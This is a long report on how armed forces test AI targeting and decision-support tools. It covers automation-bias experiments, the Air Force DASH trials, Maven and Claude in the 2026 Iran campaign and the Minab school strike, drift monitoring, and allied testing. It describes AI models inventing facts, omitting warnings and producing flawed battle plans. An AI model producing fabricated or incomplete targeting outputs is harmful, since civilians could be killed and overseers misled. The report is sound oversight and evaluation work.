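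Testers can measure an operator's awareness of the situation by pausing a simulation without warning, blanking the screens and asking where the friendly vehicles are or what the drone is about to do. An operator who has been approving the software's proposals quickly and correctly may be unable to answer. That matters if jamming cuts off the software and the operator has to carry on without it.

Testers can judge trust by comparing what operators do with how reliable the software is. If a recogniser is right 98% of the time in the desert and 80% in the forest, operators should reject more of its proposals in the forest. If they approve 95% in both places, they are not adjusting their trust to the software's reliability. Asking them how much they trust the software would not reveal this, because people can express doubts about a machine and still approve nearly everything it proposes.

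The test should also include targets that the software misses. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's bad advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. If operators find 80 of 100 hidden vehicles without the software, but only 70 when it highlights some for them, they have probably stopped searching the rest of the picture.

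### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three airmen aboard. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe a cascade of human and machine failures in which an automated decision aid made an error and the established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made it easier for that error to lead to an attack.

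The British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot's software had wrongly classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them more practice in recognising threats than in spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

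The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war and reached a similar conclusion. Crews ran the system largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack. But the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles in the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so few missiles and so many friendly aircraft, even a very low rate of false alarms was dangerous.

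This crew would have earned excellent marks for speed and accuracy in a test where every fast, descending object was a missile. To expose the weakness, testers would have had to include friendly aircraft with broken identification equipment and count how often the crew held fire.

People can also go wrong by distrusting a machine, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. The US Navy's inquiry supports a narrower version, in which the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. In either version, a test only for excessive trust would have missed the problem.

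### Experiments on automation bias

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn ran one of the largest experiments on the subject, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shapes of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they made ten identifications, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, which they could follow or ignore. The researchers varied at random whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

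People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate was 20% among those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a little more, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

These figures measure how often people changed their minds, not how often they were wrong to do so, because they also include changes to a correct answer. The participants also found the task difficult. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two answers, so they had good reason to take advice.

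Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they used only the easier rounds and looked at whether the AI's advice was right. After they adjusted for differences such as age, sex and experience of AI, the cadets changed their answer to match the AI's about 8% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 18% for the civilians. This is fairly good evidence that the cadets were less prone to automation bias, but it doesn't show that military training was the reason. The cadets volunteered, all came from one country and took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar.

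The study's other main result is weaker. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and they say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But their total of 516 trials for the cadets is close to the number of easy rounds in which cadets would have received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9, or about 524), and the civilian total fits the same pattern. The count therefore appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, a cadet who kept a correct first answer after the AI agreed with it would count as having rejected correct advice, and the 45% figure would greatly overstate algorithm aversion.

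The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, in 8.5% of cases against 4.6%. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it does suggest that officers pay attention to test results. But the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets were responding to the description. Operators told that a recogniser was "extensively tested" might likewise trust it just as much in the forest, even if their army had tested it only in the desert.

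Perhaps so few people followed bad advice because every participant answered before seeing the adviser's answer. Many drone operators would see the software's label first, possibly as a red box around a vehicle, and might never form their own opinion. Testers could try both orders with the same operators and images. If operators catch many more mistakes when they have to answer first, the army would have to decide whether catching them is worth the extra seconds.

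### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested planning software with military staff in a series of experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Several companies and one team of military programmers build tools in about two weeks. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, then try the tools in simulated combat. In May 2026 the Air Force added a version called MASH, which linked several tools together.

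| Round | Task | People without AI | Reported result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Respond to problems such as striking a target or refuelling aircraft | A first scenario, as the baseline | Decisions seven times faster, and three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write courses of action | About 19 minutes, with 48% of options valid | Under a minute, with 97% valid for the best tool |
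| MASH, May 2026 | Identify objects, match weapons and write plans | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in the same time, by one officer's account |

The gains in speed are too large to dismiss, but it is less clear how much better the decisions were. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that in the first round, American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Some of the improvement may have come from practice on the first scenario. If half the staff had used the AI first, the Air Force could have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the AI.

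The second round compared teams of people with teams that also had software, which is the right comparison for a human-machine team. But most published results describe the software's output. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the AI produced options about 400 times faster than people. The Air Force colonel in charge told DefenseScoop that recommendations came 16 times faster (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*). Neither figure measures how long a battle manager needed to check an option and decide.

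The time needed to check each solution matters because the software produced so many. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds each, checking 6,000 solutions would take almost 17 hours. A battle manager will look only at the few that the software ranks highest, so testers should measure how often those are valid. One company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and its programmers could have raised this above 90% with a single correction.

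The subtle planning errors described earlier came from this round. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives the example of an infrared weapon chosen for a cloudy day. It is not clear how many such plans the battle managers caught. The Air Force Research Laboratory recorded the managers' performance and workload, but the public accounts give no workload figures.

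In the third round, 97% of the best tool's plans were valid, against 48% of those made by people working alone. This comparison does not show how well people and the tool performed together. The director, Colonel John Ohlund, gave other reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the staff under stress, and gave them unfamiliar problems and unclassified substitutes for their usual data. One junior participant had no experience of electronic warfare. The company with the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and rewritten the briefing documents so that its software could read them. Ohlund said that none of the companies' six tools was ready for operational use.

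The simulation also handled weather poorly. Henley says in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people had to add its effects by hand, as airfield closures and delays. The 97% figure therefore doesn't show that the tools had learned to keep infrared weapons away from clouds.

If 3% of plans are invalid, battle managers will see about 30 bad ones in every 1,000. The conditions in which people wrote valid plans only half the time might also make it hard to spot those 30. But recognising a flaw in someone else's plan can be easier than writing a good one, so testers would have to measure directly how often people catch invalid plans. One lieutenant told Henley that seeing "about 80% solutions" had increased her trust in the system. That is a good sign only if participants also became better at finding what was wrong or missing in the outputs.

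MASH was harder to test because three tools from different companies passed their results to one another. If each tool were right 95% of the time and their errors were unrelated, the chain would be right about 86% of the time. A battle manager who sees only the finished plan may not notice that the first tool misidentified a ship. The Air Force was still analysing the data when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* appeared.

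In another DASH round in July 2026, software showed developers and operators measurements of each trial as it happened. The laboratory's lead scientist said that a well-designed team can free up an operator's mental resources, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no numbers for this. Ohlund wants future rounds to pose ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which would be more realistic but harder to score. The organisers could have several experienced officers grade each plan without telling them whether a person, the software or both together had written it.

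### Pilots and the X-62A

In 2023, the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, let AI software fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could take control, but DARPA reported that they did not have to during the dogfights. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the programme made 21 test flights and its engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

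The flights showed that the software could fly a real aircraft close to another one. They give much weaker evidence about how well the safety pilots work as a safeguard, because the pilots never had to step in during the dogfights. Even if all 21 flights had used the same software and none had involved a takeover, they would rule out only takeover rates above about 13% per flight. To test the safety pilots, engineers would have to introduce faults, first in a simulator, and measure how long the pilots took to notice and respond.

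A pilot can also take over too early. The War Zone reports that in an earlier DARPA test, a pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because the pilot was convinced it was dangerous. Engineers can investigate whether such a decision was right by replaying the flight in a simulator with the assistant left on and seeing whether the aircraft crashes.

Frank Kendall, who flew in the X-62A as Air Force secretary in 2024, said in July 2026 that machines can outperform human operators in some instances (Stassis 2026, *'Let the AI do it'*). That is plausible, and it complicates the case for supervision. As the worked example shows, a supervisor who intervenes often will make the results worse when the software is better than the person.

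### What exercises leave out

Exercises can reproduce the speed of combat fairly well. The DASH organisers set tight deadlines and flooded the staff with tasks, and in 2026 they changed the rules of engagement partway through.

Fatigue is harder to measure in short experiments. The simulations in the second DASH round lasted 45 minutes, and the West Point cadets typically finished their survey in 12 minutes. Neither was long enough to show how carefully an operator checks alerts in the eleventh hour of a night shift, after hundreds of correct alerts. Armies could test this quite cheaply by giving operators the same set of cases at the start and end of real shifts.

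No exercise can safely reproduce the stakes of combat. The cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of their course mark for taking part, and nobody died if they chose wrongly. It is hard to predict which way this skews the results. Horowitz and Kahn point to research suggesting that people trust algorithms less as the stakes rise, which could make operators in combat reject more good advice. Fear and haste could equally make them approve whatever appears on the screen. Testers therefore can't just add a safety margin to the results.

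Participants also know that an exercise will contain something to find. Airport security services deal with this by inserting fictional weapons into the X-ray images that staff check during ordinary shifts. An army could do the same with unarmed reconnaissance drones, as long as the software identified each planted target as fake before anyone acted on it.

### Safeguard or formality

Governments usually present human approval as a safeguard, and there are good reasons to want it. A person may know that a convoy is carrying refugees when the software does not, and a commander can answer for a decision in court. The West Point results are some evidence that trained people do not simply obey a machine.

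Critics reply that approval can become a formality when the operator has only a few seconds, no information except the software's own, and a superior who expects a yes. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) distinguishes genuine from nominal human agency. Its definition requires that people can understand and reasonably foresee what a system will do, decide in time, and act in a way that affects its use. The speed of AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran campaign has made the disagreement more urgent.

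Tests could settle much of the question of whether operator approval is a real safeguard in a particular system. If it is, operators should approve a much larger share of right proposals than of wrong ones. In the worked example, they approve 95% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones, so their decisions depend very little on whether the software is correct. Testers would need about 430 proposals of each kind to detect a gap that small reliably, and far fewer to detect a large one.

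A second test would show two groups of operators the same images with opposite recommendations. If one group approves an attack on a truck because the software labels it military, and the other rejects it because the software labels it civilian, the operators are adding almost no judgment of their own. Testers could also have some operators reject a proposed attack, then check whether the attack stops and whether anyone presses them to change their minds.

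Operators can pass all of these tests and still work under rules that make their judgement irrelevant. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to approve targets from Lavender were probably wrong, and that the confidence level their commanders would accept mattered more. If a standing order tells staff to approve anything the software rates above 80%, the order is the weakness, and testers will find it only if they run the trial under the orders that apply in combat.

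Testing operators with different amounts of time per proposal would help commanders decide how many proposals each operator should handle. Suppose operators catch 60% of planted mistakes when they have 30 seconds for each proposal, but only 15% when they have five seconds. The army could then limit each operator to two proposals a minute, and assign more operators or accept fewer attacks when the software produces more.

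## Testing systems already in use: Maven and the 2026 Iran campaign

After a system enters service, its software, its data, its operators' habits and the enemy it faces all change, so armed forces have to keep measuring how well it works. A prominent example is the Maven Smart System, which American forces used to choose targets in Iran in 2026. It has been in service for years and has grown well beyond the original project.

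### From image recognition to a targeting platform

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its analysts had far more drone video than they could watch. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, describes software that detects and identifies objects in images and video. Military commands use it to find those objects and direct analysts to unusual activity in near real time.

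The software company Palantir later built a targeting platform around this work. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, staff can plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. The platform now includes Anthropic's language model Claude. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

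An accuracy figure for the image recogniser therefore covers only one of the places where such a platform can go wrong.

| Part | Typical error | How testers can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Image recogniser | Labels a tractor as a tank | Compare labels with independently checked images |
| Target records | List a school as a barracks | Compare records with recent images and public information |
| Language model | Invents a military unit or omits a warning | Check each statement against the source documents |
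| Staff | Approve a target without checking it | Plant known mistakes and count how many they catch |

### What is public about Maven's accuracy

The best-known figures on Maven's accuracy come from a 2024 Bloomberg report on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, an early user of the system. People in the corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. In snow, Maven's figure fell below 30%, which looks like distribution shift. To judge how useful the software was, a commander would also need its false-alarm rate and the number of trials. No newer official figures appear to be public, and the software has probably changed a great deal since.

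The corps developed its use of Maven in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which began in 2020. Soldiers practised finding targets in satellite images and passing them to artillery and aircraft, and developers changed the software to meet the soldiers' needs. Emelia Probasco reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting cell of some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps wanted to make 1,000 good tactical decisions an hour, which would give each of 20 people 72 seconds per decision.

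As in an operational test, ordinary users operate the whole system in these exercises, but the published results mostly concern speed and staffing. The organisers know where every target on the range is, so they could also count wrong decisions. However, a range has few schools or clinics, so it is a poor place to learn how often the system mistakes one for a military building.

### The speed of the Iran campaign

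The United States began its air and missile campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This gives Claude a larger role than the New York Times account does. The two accounts may be compatible if other parts of Maven produced the targets and Claude helped to rank them. Ranking also needs testing, because staff have less time to question a doubtful target if a model moves it up the list.

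A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If a reviewer needed ten minutes for each, the work would take 167 hours, which about 14 people could cover in 12-hour shifts. Central Command could manage that, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published how many reviewers it had or how long they took. Some of the targets probably came from lists that planners had drawn up years earlier, so staff may have had to recheck old intelligence as well as new results.

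The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of 342 a day. If 1% of them had hit the wrong kind of target, that would be 130 strikes. No published error rate exists for the campaign, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

### AI's part in the Minab school strike

On the first day, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab, according to an Associated Press investigation cited in Keaten (2026), *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, most of them children. In September, a UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States committed war crimes in this strike and another in the city of Lamerd. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than criminal courts use. Central Command denies responsibility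 for the Lamerd strike. Keaten's account of the findings does not mention AI.

The American military has investigated the Minab strike but had not released its findings by late September. An official told Egypt Independent that the results reached Central Command in April, and that their release was delayed by the need to look further into failures going back years. Public knowledge of the inquiry therefore comes from leaks. They are fairly consistent on one point, that the military was using outdated intelligence. Just Security describes a preliminary finding that old target coding still marked the site as military.

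It should have been possible to find the error. The school was once inside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, but a wall separated the two by 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis reported by Military Times. The school had its own website, and the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. An American analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the strike, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. Others missed the analyst's note, and the military's databases were not properly connected.

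Three sources told CNN that the targeting software displayed alerts to recheck old intelligence and that staff ignored them to move faster, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If this is right, the software detected that the record was out of date, but nothing held the strike back until someone had checked it.

It is still unknown whether AI selected the school. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon about this in March. The New York Times reported that investigators examined whether AI models or other data tools were to blame, but their answer is not public. Semafor's anonymous sources blame people rather than AI. Neither their account nor the claim that Maven chose the school is an official finding.

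AI could also have contributed without choosing the target. An article in Lawfare argues that bad data probably led to the strike and that AI lets bad data cause harm much faster and on a much larger scale. The general point is sound, but to show that it explains Minab, investigators would need to know when the school entered the target list, whether software moved it up the list, and how long anyone spent checking it. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of such decisions.

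Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the platform. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which appears to draw on Bloomberg's reporting, says Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff also review planned targets more thoroughly before a strike. But Maven cannot correct the military's official intelligence databases, so an outdated record can stay there even after someone notices it.

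To check whether these changes work, testers would need to examine more than the image recogniser. They could add 50 outdated records of military buildings that are now schools or clinics to a copy of the database, then count how many end up on an approved target list. If ten did, the process would be missing about 20% of such errors, with a plausible range of 10% to 34%.

### How continuous testing works

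Continuous testing starts with a log. For each target, the platform should record the images and documents it used, the version of each model, the output, the operator's decision and how long it took. Without this log, investigators can't tell a software error from a bad record or a careless approval.

Testers can also use the log to draw a random sample of outputs for people to check. The sample should include outputs in which the model was very confident. As with Lavender, testers should also sample places where the software found nothing, and the checkers should judge each case before they see the software's answer.

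Checking results against correct answers takes time, so testers add automatic alarms that work without those answers. These compare incoming data with the data from the original tests. An alarm might sound when snow makes images much brighter, when a new camera enters service, or when the recogniser reports half as many vehicles as it did last week. Such a drop could mean that the recogniser is missing vehicles or that the enemy has withdrawn, so someone has to investigate. The simplest alarm for target records flags those that are old.

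An alarm also needs a rule for what happens after it goes off. If 300 of 1,000 target records are overdue for review and each review takes 20 minutes, the reviews will take 100 hours of work. A commander in a hurry may tell staff to dismiss the alarms unless the platform blocks each overdue target until a named person has reviewed it.

After an update, testers run regression tests on stored cases and compare the new version with the old one case by case. Suppose the old version was right on 900 of 1,000 cases and the new one is right on 920. It might have corrected 50 mistakes and made 30 new ones. If most of the new mistakes are clinics labelled as barracks, the army should keep the old version despite its lower score. The dozens of changes to Maven after Minab needed this kind of comparison.

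If a new version performs badly in the field, the army can roll back to the previous one. To do so, it must have kept that version, checked that it still works with the rest of the platform, and decided in advance what result will trigger the switch. Rolling back prevents new mistakes but doesn't remove old ones from the target list, so staff can use the log to find and recheck every target the faulty version affected.

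### How many cases it takes to notice a decline

Suppose an army's recogniser was 90% accurate when it entered service. The army wants to know if accuracy falls to 80%. It accepts a 5% false-alarm rate, meaning a 5% chance of an alarm when accuracy is still 90%. It also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of an alarm if accuracy really has fallen to 80%. The number of checked cases it needs is approximately

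n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² = 68.9, or 69 cases.

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% power. In 69 cases, a recogniser that is still 90% accurate will make about seven mistakes, while one that has dropped to 80% will make about 14. The army has to set the alarm between those two numbers. If the alarm sounds at 12 mistakes, the false-alarm rate is 4% and the power is 75%. If it sounds at 11, they are 8% and 84%. The army cannot get exactly 5% and 80% because mistakes come in whole numbers.

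Small declines take much longer to notice. The table assumes that staff can establish the truth in ten cases a day.

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Checked cases needed | Time at ten cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 253 | 26 days |
| 80% | 69 | 7 days |
| 70% | 20 | 2 days |

If the recogniser identifies 500 objects a day, a fall in accuracy to 80% causes 50 extra mistakes a day, or 350 a week.

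Repeating the test makes a false alarm more likely. An army that runs it every week with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if accuracy never changes. Staff may start to ignore the alarms. Cutting the rate to 1% reduces the yearly chance of a false alarm to 41% but raises the number of cases needed each week from 69 to about 108.

### Finding the right answer in wartime

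Obtaining ground truth for those 69 cases is harder than doing the arithmetic. After an attack, analysts usually assess whether the weapon destroyed its target, not whether the target was military, so a missile that hits a school exactly where planners aimed it could count as a success.

Testers also cannot rely on the database that the software uses. If they had scored a targeting system against the outdated record for Minab, they would have marked "military" as the correct answer. They need evidence from another source, such as recent images, public maps, intercepted messages or people on the ground. Some of this evidence will arrive weeks later or not at all.

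As with combat video, the cases that staff manage to confirm may be the easy ones. Suppose testers draw 200 identifications at random but can establish the truth for only 69, mostly vehicles in the open. The recogniser is still right in 90% of those, but in only 75% of the other 131, which are under trees and netting. Its accuracy over all 200 has fallen to 80%, but the test result is still 90%, so the decline goes undetected. The army would also have to check a random sample of the difficult cases and report how many it could not resolve.

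### What language models add

A recogniser chooses from a fixed set of labels, while a language model can write almost anything, including invented facts. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark called HalluLens, on which leading models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions, and to as many as 94% of questions about things that do not exist. These percentages are a poor guide to Maven's current error rate, because the benchmark dates from early 2025, companies have since released much better models, and a model in a targeting platform can look up documents.

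Testers can ask the model about invented sites and units to see whether it responds that it has no information. They should also check every statement in a sample of its reports against the documents. If errors are unrelated and each statement has a 99% chance of being right, about 18% of reports with 20 statements will contain at least one error.

Omissions are harder to spot because a summary can be accurate and still leave out a crucial fact. Testers could insert a note on page 40 of a long file saying that a building is now a school, then check whether the model's summary includes it.

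The wording of a question can also affect the model's answer. "Confirm that this building is military" may make the model more likely to say yes than "Is this building military?" would. Testers can put 200 questions to the model in five wordings each and count how often the answer changes. A consistent answer may still be wrong, because a model that relies on an outdated record can make the same mistake in all five wordings.

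Most language models also generate text partly at random, so the same wording can produce different answers. If a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, five attempts will all be right only 77% of the time. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence of reliability, and testers should repeat the most important questions many times.

Testers also have more models to evaluate. On 1 May 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use, the Pentagon raised the number of companies whose leading models could run on its most secret networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry say it did not expand its testing capacity to match. If each company released four new versions a year, testers would face a new one about every 11 days, and under the 30-day deployment rule they would be working on several at once.

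### GAO's survey of ten projects

GAO's October 2026 report offers some evidence of how far the Pentagon monitors its AI. The auditors surveyed ten officials, each working on a different project. The projects included tools for recognising targets, processing surveillance and making tactical decisions. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main results:

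- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
- Four said the project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after fielding.

The first result is partly good news, since a team that has found a risk can act on it. The third is more worrying. Some projects were at an early stage, which may explain the uncertainty, but engineers need to plan the log and the checks while they design the system.

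Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, a result of three out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 7% to 65%.

The Pentagon's AI office has a Responsible AI Division whose tasks include testing and monitoring. In February 2026, only three of its ten authorized posts were filled, or one person for every 126 reported uses of AI. GAO reported that the department was unlikely to fill the rest. The armed services do most of the practical work themselves, but officials told GAO that they wanted more access to people who understood the guidelines.

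A council that brings together the department's responsible-AI staff did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the GAO report. Officials from four parts of the department said the council could have helped with problems they had during that period. The council has since resumed meeting but still has no charter.

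GAO recommended that the AI office define the council's roles and meeting schedule and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations but had not acted on either by 22 October, only eight days after the report came out. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, distinguished the memorandum containing the principles from a formal department instruction. Hegseth said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", so project managers may not expect much trouble if they delay monitoring.

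### Proposals for routine benchmarking

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers can compare models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the Pentagon make such tests routine. Companies would have to complete them before winning a contract, and the AI office would keep a central collection of benchmarks and results. The tests would cover particular regions and missions, and people working with models. The proposal also calls for an extra $10 million and for repeating the benchmarks after a model is fielded.

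This would make it easier to choose among eight suppliers. The central collection would save each command from writing its own tests, and would also expose changes a supplier made to a model without telling the military. The Pentagon would need to keep many of the tasks secret, or companies could train their models on the answers.

Benchmarks are less useful for detecting changes on the battlefield. The Federation of American Scientists expects repeated tests to reveal model drift, the decline of a model's performance over time. But if the model and the test images stay the same, the score will too, even if the enemy has started covering its tanks with netting. Testers would have to keep adding recent cases from the field, which again require ground truth. Benchmarking can therefore supplement random checks of a system's daily output but cannot replace them.

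The proposal notes that experts have not agreed how often to retest a fielded model, and recommends that the Pentagon study the question. One way to decide is to estimate how many extra mistakes could build up between tests. In the earlier example, a fall from 90% to 80% caused 50 extra mistakes a day. With monthly tests, there could be 1,500 before anyone noticed. That might be acceptable in software that sorts photographs for later study, but not in software that proposes targets.

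## What allies and the United Nations have agreed on testing

NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025, so officers from many allied countries may now use targeting software that their own governments never tested. Allies fight side by side and often buy the same equipment, so sharing test results could save them time and money. So far they have agreed on broad principles, opened test sites to one another and held joint trials. They do not appear to have a general rule requiring one ally to accept another's AI test results.

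### Test sites for hire

*Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) lists American test and evaluation agreements with 11 countries, including Britain, France, Germany and Australia. A separate programme links the United States with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Under these agreements, a country can use another's test facilities and pay for each use, or the two can test together. The Pentagon can also send staff to work at foreign sites.

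An army that wanted to test its drones in snow could rent a range in Norway instead of building one. Stanley-Lockman argues that allies would also be reassured to see a system perform predictably in an unfamiliar environment, because it would show that the system is not suited only to American tests. A foreign range is useful for such a test because its terrain is less likely to appear in the training data. Stanley-Lockman thinks joint test sites might be technically better, but they require shared budgets and political coordination, so paying for access is quicker.

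The study found that testing was an important but neglected part of allied cooperation on AI, and that the main agreements included few Indo-Pacific partners.

### NATO and the European Defence Agency

NATO's 2021 AI strategy sets out six principles of responsible use. Under the principle of reliability, each AI application should have a well-defined use, and allies should test its safety, security and robustness for that use throughout its life. In February 2023, NATO's Data and AI Review Board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI. NATO's revised strategy of July 2024 added the goal of an alliance-wide system for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) that would draw on existing test centres.

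NATO does not appear to have published a finished certification standard with set tests or pass marks. If it publishes one, each ally will decide whether to adopt it, as with other NATO standards.

The European Defence Agency helps EU members develop military equipment together. According to Stanley-Lockman, it keeps a database of test facilities and has a mandate to harmonise practice among more than 100 of them. Its 2025 white paper on trustworthy military AI is only advisory. The EU's AI Act sets binding requirements for high-risk civilian systems but exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, so it does not specify which tests a member should run on a military drone's target recogniser.

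### The AUKUS trial at Upavon

AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, held its first AI trial on 28 April 2023 at Upavon in southern England. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory organised it, and more than 70 military staff, officials and contractors took part. Drones running the three countries' software flew as a swarm and had to detect and track military vehicles on the ground in real time. The teams also exchanged models between countries and retrained models mid-flight. The British government described both as world firsts.

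Exchanging models is useful in a coalition because one country may already have a recogniser for a vehicle that another has just encountered. But a model that works with one country's camera may do worse with another's. If three countries each bring one model and one type of drone, there are nine possible pairings, six of which put one country's model on another country's drone. Ruling out a 5% error rate takes 59 error-free trials for each of those six, or 354 in all. If a model is retrained in flight, its trials have to be repeated.

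The trial showed that the three countries could exchange and update models. The governments' announcement gave no error rates or number of trials, so outsiders cannot tell how accurate the models were afterwards.

In late 2023 the partners held another trial in South Australia, where they attacked the communications and navigation of American and British ground robots. Allies can be good red teams for one another because each knows attack methods that the others may not have tried.

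### Why allies repeat one another's tests

Allies may not count errors in the same way. Suppose testers show a recogniser 1,000 vehicles, and it misses 50 and mislabels 20 of the rest. A country that counts only wrong labels among the vehicles detected will report an error rate of 2.1%, while one that also counts missed vehicles will report 7%. Both figures are correct, but a buyer who does not know the definitions may wrongly conclude that the recogniser did better in the first country's test.

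The ally's test conditions may also differ from those the buyer expects. Suppose the tests match the conditions of 60% of the buyer's planned missions, and the other 40% will be in snow. If the recogniser mislabels 2% of vehicles in the tested conditions and 20% in snow, its error rate over all the missions will be 9.2%. The buyer could sensibly accept the ally's results for the missions without snow and run its own tests only in snow.

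To use an ally's test results, the buyer needs to know which version the ally tested, in what conditions, and how the testers established the ground truth. The ally may not want to share this information, because test images can reveal what a sensor can detect, and an enemy can use a list of failures to work out how to hide. Companies may also treat the data as trade secrets. In 2024 the United States exempted much of its defence trade with Australia and Britain from export licences, but it kept a list of excluded technologies.

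Differences in law and policy are harder to remove. Stanley-Lockman warns that if allies build decision-support systems on different legal, doctrinal or policy assumptions, a coalition may field systems that some members cannot use. Britain, for example, is a party to Additional Protocol I and the United States is not, so the two could accept the same measured error rate for a weapon and still disagree about whether they may use it.

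A common test report would solve part of the problem. It could list the software version, the test conditions, the number of trials and the count of each type of error, without including the images. Allies would still have to trust that the tests were done properly, or send someone to observe them.

### Agreements open to more countries

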